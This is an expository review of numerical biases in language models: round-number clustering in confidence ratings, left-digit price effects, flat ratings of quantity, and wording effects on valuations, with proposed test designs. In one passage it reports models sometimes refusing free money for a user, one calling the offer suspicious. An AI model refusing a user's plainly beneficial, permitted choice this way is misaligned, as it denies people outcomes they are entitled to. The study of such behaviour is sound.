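| Response scale | Multiples of 5, GPT-5.2 | Multiples of 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 94% | 97% |
| 0 to 97 | 89% | 94% |
| 0 to 73 | 77% | 82% |
| 3 to 38 | 58% | 65% |

The preference for round numbers weakened but persisted in all six models. On a scale of 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of confidence ratings fell clearly outside the range, and the ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than on a scale of 0 to 100. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 caused a similar problem, as the models kept giving numbers near 100 even though 60 now meant no confidence. A developer who used an odd scale to discourage rounding would probably get worse confidence ratings.

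In a later part of the study described above, Jhang found clearer evidence that shorter scales can reduce accuracy. Four models solved word problems in which the correct probability follows from figures in the text. When the problems gave percentages, answering on a scale of 0 to 13 or 0 to 15 instead of 0 to 100 raised the average error by about 7 percentage points, even though the share of answers that repeated a percentage word for word from the problem fell from 31% to under 2%.

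Jhang's result is compatible with Dai and Wang's. Meta-d′ depends on whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, whereas Jhang measured the distance from a correct number. The scales also differed, and Jhang did not test 0 to 20. A probability of 40% is 8 on a scale of 0 to 20 but 5.2 on a scale of 0 to 13, and a model without much room to reason may get the conversion wrong.

### Labels and grades

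Clustering also limits how people can use a model's stated confidence. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B to label 872 film reviews as positive or negative and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The model used eight values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98), and more than half of its ratings were 95. Across four datasets, the five most common values made up 92% of Qwen's ratings and 96% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the models reasoned first, these shares fell only to 89% and 90%.

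Suppose a company wants the model to label reviews only where it is at least 98% accurate, and to send the rest to a person. With only eight distinct values, the company has few thresholds to choose from. One threshold sends 23.6% of the reviews to people and leaves the model 97.9% accurate on the rest. The next sends 39.7% to people. A scale of 0 to 9 didn't help, because most answers were 8 or 9. Having so few distinct values also creates ties when the scores are used as training rewards.

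In *CBEVAL*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) had a model grade 1,000 student essays on a scale from 1 to 100. The grades clustered on multiples of 5, and the most common was 65. Shaikh and colleagues call this a round-number bias, but they had no human grades for the same essays. Many teachers also mark in steps of five, and essay grading isn't precise enough to show that a 65 should have been a 63.

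Some of the numbers models favour, such as 95, are not especially round. In Woodin and colleagues' corpus, multiples of ten were much more common than other numbers of similar size, as were numbers like 25 and 250. But other multiples of 5, such as 65 and 95, were hardly more common than unround numbers. Dai and Wang suggest that models choose round values because those tokens are frequent in training text, which fits 90 and 100 well. For 95, the explanation would have to involve how people write about confidence specifically, since statisticians have made 95% a standard figure there. Woodin and colleagues' result can't rule this out because it covers numbers up to a million in general English.

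Models do not favour round numbers in every task. The paper *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that assistants tend to avoid round numbers when they pick a number freely, but base models do not.

### Bias or honest vagueness?

A person who says "about 90%" usually means somewhere between 85% and 95%, and a listener who understands this isn't misled. A model's answer of 90 may be approximate in the same way. Dai and Wang required a single whole number, so the models could express imprecision only by giving a round one. In pilot tests without that requirement, about 8% of the answers were ranges such as "85–90" or numbers that were not whole.

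If models round to signal vagueness, they might also understand the signal when someone else uses it. Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* with GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one scenario, Daniel buys an electric kettle and tells a friend, "It cost $50." The model then gives the probability that the kettle cost $50, $51 and so on. The researchers compared these probabilities with earlier judgments from people.

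People were somewhat more inclined to take a price literally when it was a precise figure like $51 than when it was round. The models showed a large effect in the opposite direction, treating round prices as exact and precise ones as approximate. They had roughly accurate information about what kettles, watches and laptops cost, since their estimates of typical prices correlated at about 0.9 with people's. But they apparently did not account for why a speaker would choose a round number.

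This counts against the idea that models round for the same reason as people, but not decisively. All three models date from 2024. A preference for round numbers could also have produced the result by itself. If a model assigns a higher probability to a price of $50 than to $51, whatever Daniel said, it would seem to interpret "$50" exactly and "$51" loosely. A model might also use round numbers appropriately without being able to interpret them.

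Testing whether models round more when they know less would be more direct, but people who use the numbers most need to know whether finer answers carry information that rounding discards. For example, a model could be made to choose freely among confidence levels of 93%, 95% and 97%. If it was right equally often at all three, rounding them to 95% would lose nothing and would avoid implying false precision. Rounding would discard useful information if the model was right more often at 97% than at 93%. The same reasoning applies to whether rounding makes a forecaster less accurate.

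Merdjanovska and colleagues come closest to running this test. They replaced the written confidence with an average weighted by token probabilities, like the expected score in the essay example. They averaged the tens digit and the units digit separately and added the results, which is an approximation because the probabilities for the units digit depend on the tens digit. Qwen3-32B's confidence went from at most 12 distinct values per dataset to at least 630. In the film review example, the company could now reach 98% accuracy by sending 28.1% of the reviews to people instead of 39.7%.

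The finer numbers contained a little extra information. Merdjanovska and colleagues emphasize a measure of how accurate the remaining answers are as one discards more of the least confident ones. It rose from 0.713 to 0.736. But they calculate it in a way that penalizes ties, so even meaningless variation in confidence might have raised the score. AUROC is a stricter test because it gives a tie half credit, the same as a coin toss would earn on average, and it rose only from 0.661 to 0.670.

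Averaging the confidence from four separate runs did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.678 for Qwen3-32B. It also raised the AUROC for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose token probabilities were not available, from 0.691 to 0.705. These results suggest that rounding removes some real distinctions in confidence, but that recovering them still leaves scores that often fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

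## Do models give too much weight to the leftmost digit?

Round numbers also affect how people read prices. The left-digit effect makes $4.99 seem more than a cent cheaper than $5.00, and it appears in real purchases. In *More than a Penny's Worth*, Strulov-Shlain analyzed sales of 3,500 products at 25 US retail chains. Customers responded to a one-cent rise from a price ending in 99 as if it were more than 20 cents. Retailers use prices ending in 99 but seem to underestimate the effect. According to Chicago Booth Review, an earlier version of the study found that shoppers treated the extra cent as 15 to 25 cents, while stores set prices as if shoppers treated it as 1.5 to 3 cents.

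In *Left-Digit Bias at Lyft* (2023), List, Muir and colleagues studied more than 600 million sessions on the ride-hailing app and ran a field experiment with 21 million users. Cutting a fare from $14.00 to $13.99 had about the same effect as a 50-cent discount. "Left-digit" is a slightly loose name, because both fares start with a 1 but differ in the number of whole dollars. The researchers estimate that fares ending in 99 cents could add about $160 million a year to Lyft's profits.

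### The standard model

Economists usually describe the effect with a single number, θ, which measures how far a buyer neglects the lower digits:

perceived price = (1 − θ) × price + θ × price with its lower digits dropped.

A buyer with θ = 0 reads prices exactly, and one with θ = 1 ignores the cents. With θ = 0.2, the two prices become

$4.99: 0.8 × 4.99 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.792

$5.00: 0.8 × 5.00 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.000

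The cent between $4.99 and $5.00 feels like about 21 cents, close to the supermarket estimate, while the cent between $4.98 and $4.99 feels like only 0.8 cents. The model therefore predicts that buyers underreact to most price changes and overreact at whole dollars. These errors cancel over a full dollar, so $4.00 and $5.00 still feel a dollar apart.

The model also explains a pattern that the research blog Data Colada describes. People tend to treat the gap between $2.99 and $4.00 as larger than the gap between $3.00 and $4.01, although both are $1.01. With θ = 0.2, the perceived gaps are about $1.21 and $1.01.

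In *Left-Digit Bias*, Patel (2026) calls the experimental evidence that buyers misperceive prices mixed and offers another explanation, that people only consider products below some whole-dollar limit. Someone who ignores anything priced at $5 or more will buy at $4.99 but not at $5.00, even though they know the difference is one cent. The same ambiguity would arise with a shopping agent, which might refuse to pay $5.00 because its user asked for something under $5.

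### Tests on shopping models

No published experiments appear to directly test language models for a left-digit effect, either in prices shown to shopping agents or simulated consumers, or in judgments about people on either side of a round age or credit score. Researchers have studied how models respond to prices in general, but we can infer little from their results about how much weight models give the leftmost digit.

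*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports price elasticities between −1.6 and −2.2 for AI shopping agents, similar to estimates for people. An elasticity of −2 means that a 1% price rise reduces purchases by about 2%. These estimates don't show whether the agents give too much weight to the leftmost digit, because two buyers can have the same average response even if one cuts back gradually as the price rises and the other cuts back mostly when it reaches a whole dollar.

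Offering a model two prices for the same product would not help much either. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which covers 17 models and more than 80,000 trials, reports that Llama 4 Maverick favored cheaper options by 93 percentage points. A model like that would probably choose $4.98 over $4.99 about as reliably as $4.99 over $5.00. The cheaper product has to be worse in some other way for the choice to show how much weight the model gives to the price difference.

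*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) came closer to a usable design. Across 113,472 trials, it measured the effect of sales claims in money. The researchers showed models two matched products, added a sales claim to one, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. GPT-4o, for example, reached that point at a premium of about 13% for headphones described as a best-seller with over 10,000 buyers.

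However, the price steps were too large to isolate a left-digit effect. The smallest increase, 2%, raised the price of the cheapest headphones from $59.99 to $61.19 and the most expensive from $199.99 to $203.99. Even this increase changes the leftmost digit, so any special reluctance to pay $60 or $200 would be mixed up with the ordinary response to a higher price.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) also has relevant data but does not test for a left-digit effect. Kireyev had 28 models choose between New York hotels costing $45 to $1,650 a night. He fitted each model's response to price in three ways: as a constant effect per dollar, as a constant effect per percentage change, and as a separate effect for each of ten price bands. Two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, were roughly indifferent to price up to about $200 and increasingly avoided rooms as prices rose above that. The bands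 are too wide to show whether choices shift sharply between $199 and $200, so this pattern can't establish a left-digit effect. Kireyev released all the models' choices, so another researcher could test for one by refitting the data with a term for the hundreds digit.

When models simulate consumers, a preference for round numbers can look like a left-digit effect. *LLM-SAA* (2026) compares model-generated estimates of what people would pay with real survey answers. In one survey, people said how much they would add to a base price of 44 Philippine pesos for a better product. Both their answers and the model-generated ones were often multiples of 5.

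Adding 44 to a multiple of 5 gives a total ending in 4 or 9. Demand therefore drops just above totals such as 49 pesos, where a left-digit effect would also cause a drop. But it also drops just above totals such as 54, where the leftmost digit stays the same. A researcher looking only at the boundary between 49 and 50 could easily mistake rounded answers for a left-digit effect.

### Numbers inside the model

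Evidence from inside models makes a left-digit effect plausible, but it is among the most indirect evidence for any bias covered so far. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that models represent each digit of a number separately. Each digit's representation is circular, like a clock face with ten hours, so 9 is next to 0.

The researchers were trying to explain why models' wrong answers in numerical tasks often have individual digits wrong instead of being close to the correct value. For example, a model might write 447 when the correct answer is 347, which gets only one digit wrong but is off by 100.

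In a representation like this, moving from 38 to 39 changes one digit, while moving from 39 to 40 changes two. If a model judged the difference between numbers by how much their digits differ, it would judge the second step to be larger. But a model can also combine the digits correctly, by giving the tens digit ten times the weight of the units digit. We can't tell which weights a model uses from the digit-by-digit representation. *Benford's Curse* (2025) documents an excess of small digits in the numbers models write, but we can't infer the weights from that either.

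Models sometimes take shortcuts when they compare quantities. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested models on comparisons between measurements such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. Accuracy fell when the two quantities were close, and the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units predicted the models' preferences. The models seemed to weigh these cues instead of relying only on an exact conversion to a common unit. They may also use other shortcuts, including one based on the leftmost digit, but the study did not test for that one.

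In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) looked for boundaries in how six models with up to about 9 billion parameters represent numbers. He placed numbers in sentences such as "Approximately 95 cases were observed" and recorded the models' hidden states, the lists of values they compute at each layer. He then measured the distance between the hidden states for every pair of numbers.

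Cacioli compared these distances with two predictions. The first depends only on the ratio between the numbers, and the second adds a fixed amount when one number has more digits than the other. The second prediction fitted better at 10 and 100, in every model and at every layer in the main analysis, and the improvement was much larger at 100 than at 10. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, for example, adding the fixed amount raised the correlation with the measured distances by an average of 0.32 at 100, but by only 0.02 at 150, where the number of digits does not change.

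This is evidence of stretching at a digit-count boundary, not a left-digit boundary. From 99 to 100, the number gains a digit, and many models need an extra token to write it. The leftmost digit falls from 9 to 1, so a model that relied on that digit alone would rank 100 below 99. From 39 to 40, the number of digits stays the same and the leftmost digit rises by one. Most of the price, age and score comparisons that matter here are of this second kind.

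Cacioli's test around 100 used numbers from 70 to 130, which include left-digit boundaries at 80 and 90. But the analysis treated all numbers below 100 as one group, so it cannot show whether the representations are also spaced farther apart across 80 and 90.

Even a stretched representation would not prove that a model's judgments are distorted. Hidden states contain many kinds of information, and those for 99 and 100 may be far apart partly because 100 has an extra digit. A judgment about price might use only the information about the number's size. Three of the model families Cacioli tested, Llama, Mistral and Phi, showed stretching at the boundary, but their answers did not reliably place numbers on the correct side of it.

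A model's internal representations and its answers can also differ in accuracy. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested smaller open models on comparisons such as 5.7 × 10² against 580. A simple classifier that read the models' hidden states picked the larger number more than 90% of the time. When asked directly, the models were right only 50% to 70% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The reverse could also happen, with a model correcting for a distorted representation at one layer before it answers.

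### How to test it directly

A direct test would raise a price in equal steps and check whether the step across a whole dollar has an unusually large effect. Suppose a language model chooses between two jars of jam. The plainer one always costs the same, while the better one goes up five cents at each step. The table shows the perceived size of each step under the standard model of left-digit bias.

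| Price of the better jam | Perceived rise, θ = 0 | Perceived rise, θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $4.87 to $4.92 | 5 cents | 4 cents |
| $4.92 to $4.97 | 5 cents | 4 cents |
| $4.97 to $5.02 | 5 cents | 24 cents |
| $5.02 to $5.07 | 5 cents | 4 cents |

These prices avoid endings of 99 and 00, which a model might associate with discounts or quality. The price of the plainer jam should make the choice close, so that small changes in perceived price have a visible effect.

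The researcher would then fit

log-odds of choosing the better jam = *a* − *s* × price − *J* × *B*,

where *B* is 1 if the price is at least $5 and 0 otherwise. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of choosing the better jam divided by the probability of not choosing it. *s* is the ordinary effect of a dollar, and *J* is the extra drop at the boundary. Under the standard model, θ = *J*/(*s* + *J*). If the log-odds fell by 0.04 at each ordinary step and by 0.24 at the step across $5, then *s* would be 0.8, *J* would be 0.2 and θ would be 0.2.

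The effect could be hard to detect from choices alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 45%, a researcher would need about 1,600 choices at each of the two prices. Using token probabilities, where they are available, would take much less computation. Sun and Zhang (2025) used them in *From Model Choice to Model Belief* to study how simulated consumers respond to prices, and needed about a twentieth of the computation.

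The experiment should cover many whole-dollar boundaries and also points where the dollar amount does not change. If the response jumped as much at $4.70 as at a whole-dollar boundary, the leftmost digit would not explain the jump. The step from $9.97 to $10.02 needs a separate analysis because it also adds a digit.

Adding a fixed delivery fee of 40 cents would help distinguish a left-digit effect from a limit on total spending. The jump would stay at a listed price of $5.00 if it came from a left-digit effect, but would move to $4.60 if it came from a $5 limit on the total. This test would not rule out the kind of limit Patel proposes, which applies to the listed price.

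Judgments about people need more care, because some thresholds have real consequences. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) notes that the two largest government-sponsored buyers of US mortgages required a credit score of 620 during the period it covers. Lenders were also much more likely to reject applicants whose debt payments exceeded 50% of their income. A model that treats 49% and 51% very differently may simply have learned how lenders behave. A pass mark could have the same effect in grading. Credit scores of 699 and 700 would be a better test, as long as no lending rule in the prompt or in common use changes at 700.

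## Do ratings and valuations respond enough to quantity?

Scale insensitivity means that a large difference in quantity changes the answer too little. It is the opposite of a left-digit effect, which makes a small difference in price seem too large. The best-known evidence for scale insensitivity in people comes from a survey about birds.

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, Exxon expected the authorities to value the damage by asking people what they would pay to prevent such harm. It hired economists to investigate whether such surveys give valid answers. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked people in two shopping malls what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil that kill migrating waterfowl. Each person read only one figure for how many birds the covers would save.

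| Birds saved | Respondents | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

Saving a hundred times as many birds raised the mean by 10% and did not change the median. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, blames results like this on poor survey design. The questionnaire also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so anyone who noticed the shares saw three small and rather similar numbers. Shoppers filled in the form by themselves, and a few gave very large amounts that distorted the means. After trimming the extreme answers, Carson found that payments rose significantly with the share of birds saved. He concedes that even the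 trimmed figures did not rise at every step, and that the survey should probably count as evidence of insensitivity.

Carson accepts that surveys can produce answers like these, but argues that better surveys usually need not, and cites more than 30 other relevant tests. The same doubt applies to research on language models, where a flat response may come from the model or from how the researcher asked.

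### How fast should the answer grow?

Psychologists often describe the response to quantity with a power law:

rating = β × quantity^ρ

Here β is the rating of a single unit, and the exponent ρ measures how quickly ratings grow with quantity. If ρ is 1, ten times the quantity gets ten times the rating. If ρ is 0.3, a tenfold increase in quantity only doubles the rating, because 10^0.3 is about 2. If ρ is 0.03, the same increase raises the rating by about 7%. The mean payments for 2,000 and 200,000 birds give a ρ of about 0.02, and the line Carson fitted to the trimmed data gives about 0.07.

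As with the donor's trees, an exponent below 1 is not necessarily a mistake, though forecasts that ignore the time horizon can violate probability theory. Carson points out that economic theory predicts people should not pay less for more of something they want, but does not predict how much more they should pay. The case for bias is therefore strongest when the answer hardly changes, changes in the wrong direction, or is incompatible with another answer the same model gave to the same question.

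### Early tests on models

In an informal test from 2023, a tester asked GPT-3.5 what share of revenue a company should spend on a problem that made each affected employee lose a day's work every week. The suggested share stopped rising once the problem affected more than a quarter of the workforce. The model did respond to the size of the problem when the tester asked all the questions in one conversation, starting with the smallest problem. Larger experiments have since found the same thing.

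Other early work was on how people compare numbers. People are quicker to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are far apart (the distance effect), when both are small (the size effect), and when the larger is a greater multiple of the smaller (the ratio effect). A common explanation is that people place numbers on a mental line, with larger numbers closer together.

Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023), in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, tested six small models, including BERT and GPT-2, for the distance, size and ratio effects. The models have no reaction times to measure, so the researchers assumed that two numbers are harder for a model to tell apart when its internal representations of them are more alike. Simple lines and curves explained on average 95% of the variation in similarity for the distance effect, 65% for size and 79% for ratio.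 These fits are less impressive than they look because the researchers used only the numbers 1 to 9 and averaged the similarities first, which left eight points for each distance or size line. The results suggest that something like a squeezed number line can arise from text alone, but they don't show that it distorts a model's judgments.

### Rating gains and losses

In the most detailed study of ratings, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose amounts from £0.20 to £12. Some prompts described a game in which the model wins a stated amount if it picks the correct one of two shapes. The model then rated the win from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Other prompts did the same for losses. Marks and Vollberg do not take the ratings as evidence that models feel anything.

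In the main condition, each amount appeared in its own prompt, with no other amounts in the model's context. The table gives the fitted results for the nine assistants.

| Model | Rating of a £1 gain | ρ, gains | ρ, losses | Effect of a tenfold larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 48 | 0.03 | 0.01 | +7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 0.03 | 0.13 | +7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 28 | 0.11 | 0.19 | +29% |
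| Gemini 3 Flash | 38 | 0.15 | 0.35 | +41% |
| GPT-5 nano | 27 | 0.16 | 0.17 | +45% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | +58% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25 | 0.22 | 0.37 | +66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22 | 0.24 | 0.15 | +74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 0.30 | 0.27 | +100% |

The tenth model, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, had an exponent of about 0.07 in an earlier run with slightly different prompts.

All the exponents are far below 0.88, the standard human figure that Marks and Vollberg cite, but this can't show that the models' ratings are flatter than people's would be. The human figure comes from choices between gambles, not from ratings of feelings, and no people answered these prompts. Eight of the nine assistants rated a £1 gain more intensely than a £1 loss, whereas people in a similar experiment rated gains and losses about equally. Gemini 3 Flash put gains of £6 or more at the top of the scale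 but losses of the same size about halfway down.

Leaving room for larger sums on a scale that ends at 50 does not explain why the models' ratings were so flat. When a prompt contains a single amount, it doesn't show that £12 is the largest in the experiment, so a model could reasonably reserve the top ratings for something like a lottery win. A power-law scale that rated a penny 1 and a million pounds 50 would have a ρ of only 0.21, which is close to what several models showed. But that scale would rate a £1 gain below 3, and the models rated it between 14 and 48.

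The scale's upper limit matters most for GPT-4o mini, which rated a £1 gain at 48 and so had little room to rate larger gains higher. The limit cannot explain why the same model rated losses at about −30 whatever their size, or why Claude Sonnet 4.5 added only two points to its rating of 25 when the gain rose from £1 to £10. Marks and Vollberg suggest trying scales with no upper limit, which would help to show how much the limit affects the ratings and might also help with graders that avoid extreme marks.

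### Seeing the amounts together

Marks and Vollberg tested two of the models in two further conditions. In one, each prompt included the ratings the model had already given. In the other, a single prompt listed all 40 gains and losses, and the model rated them in one reply.

| Model | ρ, amounts seen alone | ρ, earlier ratings in view | ρ, all amounts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, gains | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
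| Kimi K2.5, losses | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano, gains | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 nano, losses | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

When the models rated all the amounts together, their ratings were almost proportional to the money. Marks and Vollberg found the same pattern when they replaced the game with rises and falls in a share price. The exponents were 0.26 to 0.43 when the models rated each price change alone, 0.52 to 0.68 when earlier ratings were visible, and 0.98 to 0.99 when the models rated all the changes together.

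This is the best evidence that the flat ratings are a flaw and not a considered view about money. When Kimi rated one amount at a time, its ratings implied that £10 feels only 1.6 times as good as £1. That could be a reasonable view, but when Kimi rated the amounts together, its ratings implied that £10 feels about nine times as good. The scale ended at 50 in both cases, so the limit did not force the ratings to be flat. The way the models represent numbers internally did not force this either, since the same models rated the same numbers both times.

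Similarly, people often give little weight to a quantity that is hard to judge by itself, and more weight when they can compare it with another. The shoppers in the bird survey had nothing to compare 2,000 birds with.

The straight lines may partly reflect the format of the request, since a model asked for a list of 40 ratings may spread them out evenly, whatever it is rating. Asking one question at a time with the earlier ratings in view avoids this problem, and in that condition the change was smaller and much less consistent. Some runs produced nearly straight lines, while others jumped almost at once to a high rating and stayed there. A model could also get an exponent of exactly 1 by copying the amount, so that £4 gets a 4. Marks and Vollberg checked for copied amounts and for ratings outside the scale. Only GPT-5 nano's ratings of the full list had more than a negligible number of suspect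 answers, and removing them did not change the conclusions.

### Modest ratings, sensible choices

Flat ratings would matter less if models still chose well. Marks and Vollberg also had the nine assistants choose between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Five of them (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and the two GPT-5 models) accepted the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average payoff was above the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was below it.

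They could not have done this by relying on the ratings they gave to single amounts. Suppose Kimi had valued a half chance of winning £10 at half its rating of a £10 gain. With ρ at 0.2, the equally good sure amount would be

£10 × 0.5^(1/0.2) = £10 × 0.5⁵ ≈ £0.31.

Kimi would then have turned down the gamble for a sure 40p. In fact it usually followed the average payoff, which is £5.

The other assistants chose less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the better gambles 84% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B took them 73% of the time. GPT-4o mini took the gamble 54% of the time even when it was the worse option, and Llama 4 Maverick seldom took it. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) also reports large differences between models. It tested how the size of a sum of money affects the way ten models propose to split it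 with another player.

Models' ratings and choices may differ because choosing involves comparison, rather than because models have one set of values for rating and another for choosing. A choice always puts at least two outcomes side by side, and Kimi's and GPT-5 nano's ratings became nearly proportional to quantity when they also saw outcomes side by side.

The practical risk is in systems that collect ratings one at a time and then do arithmetic with them. If an agent asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate ten separate gains of £1 and added up the answers, the total would be about 250, while a single gain of £10 would score about 27.

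### Paying for cleaner water

Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, used the kind of survey that started the debate about birds. They gave six models a published questionnaire about water quality in three American river basins. Each model advised a household of four on whether to vote for a policy that would improve the water and cost the household a fixed tax every year for five years. The tax ranged from $20 to $3,000, and the researchers collected 16,200 votes.

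The results are easier to judge when the model acts as an adviser. A person who would pay less for a larger amount of clean water than for a smaller one may have odd tastes or may have been confused, but an adviser who recommends doing so has made an error.

Measuring how a valuation responds to quantity requires votes that respond to the price, here an annual tax. With a household income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes every time, even at $3,000 a year, and GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at that price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the tax when the improvement was in a distant watershed, but hardly at all when it was in the household's own. Only the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, became clearly less willing as the tax rose, voting yes 0% and 8% of the time, respectively, at $3,000.

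The voting format may partly explain the flat results. When Alexander and Kling asked for the highest acceptable tax instead of a vote, Haiku's typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, all well below a tax it always accepted in the referendum. They also always listed "No" before "Yes" and have not yet tried the reverse order, so a preference for the last option could have flattened the votes.

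The models did better on the quality of the water. Some policies raised every stretch of water to a given standard, and others to a stricter standard that included everything in the first. The stricter policy should be worth at least as much, and the only violation, by Haiku, was small enough to be noise. Sonnet 5 valued the less strict policy at about $1,220 a year for the local watershed and the stricter one at about $1,810. However, the test was lenient, because a policy that a model still supported at $3,000 could not come out lower than the other.

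The comparisons of area were harder. The region contained the local watershed and was about 25 times as large, so improving the region could not be worth less than improving the watershed alone. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the regional improvement below the local one in five of eight comparisons. Only one of those failures was statistically significant. In that case, Sonnet 4.5 valued the improvement for a household earning $35,000 at $1,620 a year locally and $919 across the region.

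The table shows estimates for one of the policies, which improved all the water by one level on a six-level scale. The models were advising a household with an income of $75,000. The last row comes from the people who took the original survey.

| | Local watershed | Distant watershed | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $462 | $1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $925 | $2,066 |
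| GPT-4o | over $3,000 | $936 | $2,524 |
| People | $316 | $165 | $300 |

Sonnet 5 and Terra valued the region only about 27% more than the local watershed. That may be enough, since most of the extra water is far from the household and the models, like people, valued distant water much less. The people in the survey valued the region slightly less than their own watershed, but the difference could be noise. On this measure, the newest models responded to quantity at least as well as people did.

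The models' valuations were less like people's in other ways. Averaged over all nine combinations of policy and area, Sonnet 5's were about four times as high as people's and Terra's about six times. They also rose faster with income. In studies of people, a household with 10% more income would typically pay less than 10% more for an environmental improvement, while the two models' valuations imply an increase of 10% to 22%. Alexander and Kling note that a model could pass all of their tests of quantity with a simple rule, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance.

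### When the wording moves the price

A model can set a low price and still respond to quantity. In *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025), six models decided whether a user should accept money for putting up with discomforts such as a delayed appointment. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash both accepted waits of up to five hours for around €1. Llama's price for a one-hour wait was already €0.96, so four more hours added almost nothing. Gemini's price for one hour was only €0.20, so its price may well have been in proportion to the wait, even though it put a very low value on the user's time.

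Some responses fit no theory of value. Most of the models sometimes refused free money even when there was no wait, and one model's stated reason was that such an offer was suspicious. Some models' refusal rates also jumped when the reward was exactly €10, €100 or €1,000. Small changes in wording affected the prices too. When the user described the situation in the first person, GPT-4o's price for an hour's wait fell from €5.32 to €2.49, while Gemini's rose from €0.20 to €1.19.

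Wording can have an even larger effect when a model compares products. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose between 240 pairs of hotel rooms on a user's behalf. They used the choices to work out how much more each model would pay for a feature, such as a harbor view or club access. All three would pay more for club access than guests did in an earlier study, from about twice as much for Gemini to four times as much for Llama.

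The prompt described the club at some length, including its breakfasts and evening cocktails. When Reusens and colleagues cut the description to say only that the guest had access, the club's value roughly halved for every model. They then added two sentences about the harbor view, mentioning famous people's boats and sunsets. The value of the view nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for GPT-4o and Llama.

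Length alone may not explain the higher valuations. The description of the club listed what the guest would get, and a club with free breakfast is worth more than one without. The boats and sunsets are closer to advertising, but they also make the view sound better. Padding the description with neutral words would show whether length itself raises the models' valuations.

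## Where do these biases come from?

A language model could learn a numerical bias from human text, acquire it in post-training, or produce it through the way it processes numbers. These explanations can overlap. For instance, people might write mostly round estimates, and post-training might then reward a model for giving round answers too. Comparing a base model with the assistant trained from it helps to separate the explanations. If the base model already shows a bias, post-training did not create it, but the bias could still come from either human text or the way the model processes numbers.

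### Small digits in the training text

Many collections of real-world numbers follow Benford's law, under which the share of numbers that start with the digit *d* is

P(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*).

About 30% of the numbers start with a 1 and fewer than 5% start with a 9, partly because of growth. A town of 1,000 people has to double before its population starts with a 2, while a town of 9,000 reaches 10,000 after growing by 11%. Towns that grow at similar rates therefore spend much longer with populations that start with a 1 than a 9.

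This pattern involves no human misjudgment, so it can show whether models absorb the statistics of numbers in text. *Benford's Curse* counted digits in the training text of the OLMo 2 models and found frequencies close to Benford's law. It then built a benchmark of seven kinds of arithmetic problem and balanced the answers so that each digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often. A model with no preference among digits should write each about 10% of the time.

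All six open models the researchers tested wrote too many small digits. In results for four models on four of the tasks, 1s made up between 11% and 22% of the output digits. The skew was stronger in the errors. When Mistral 7B got an answer wrong, its first wrong digit followed Benford's law closely. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to double the last number in a list that ended with 1.81 and 8.26, it named 1.81 as the last number. It correctly identified the last number in a list that ended with 1.05.

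For a real-world quantity, a low first digit is a sensible guess. The models seem to have applied a real pattern to problems where it doesn't hold.

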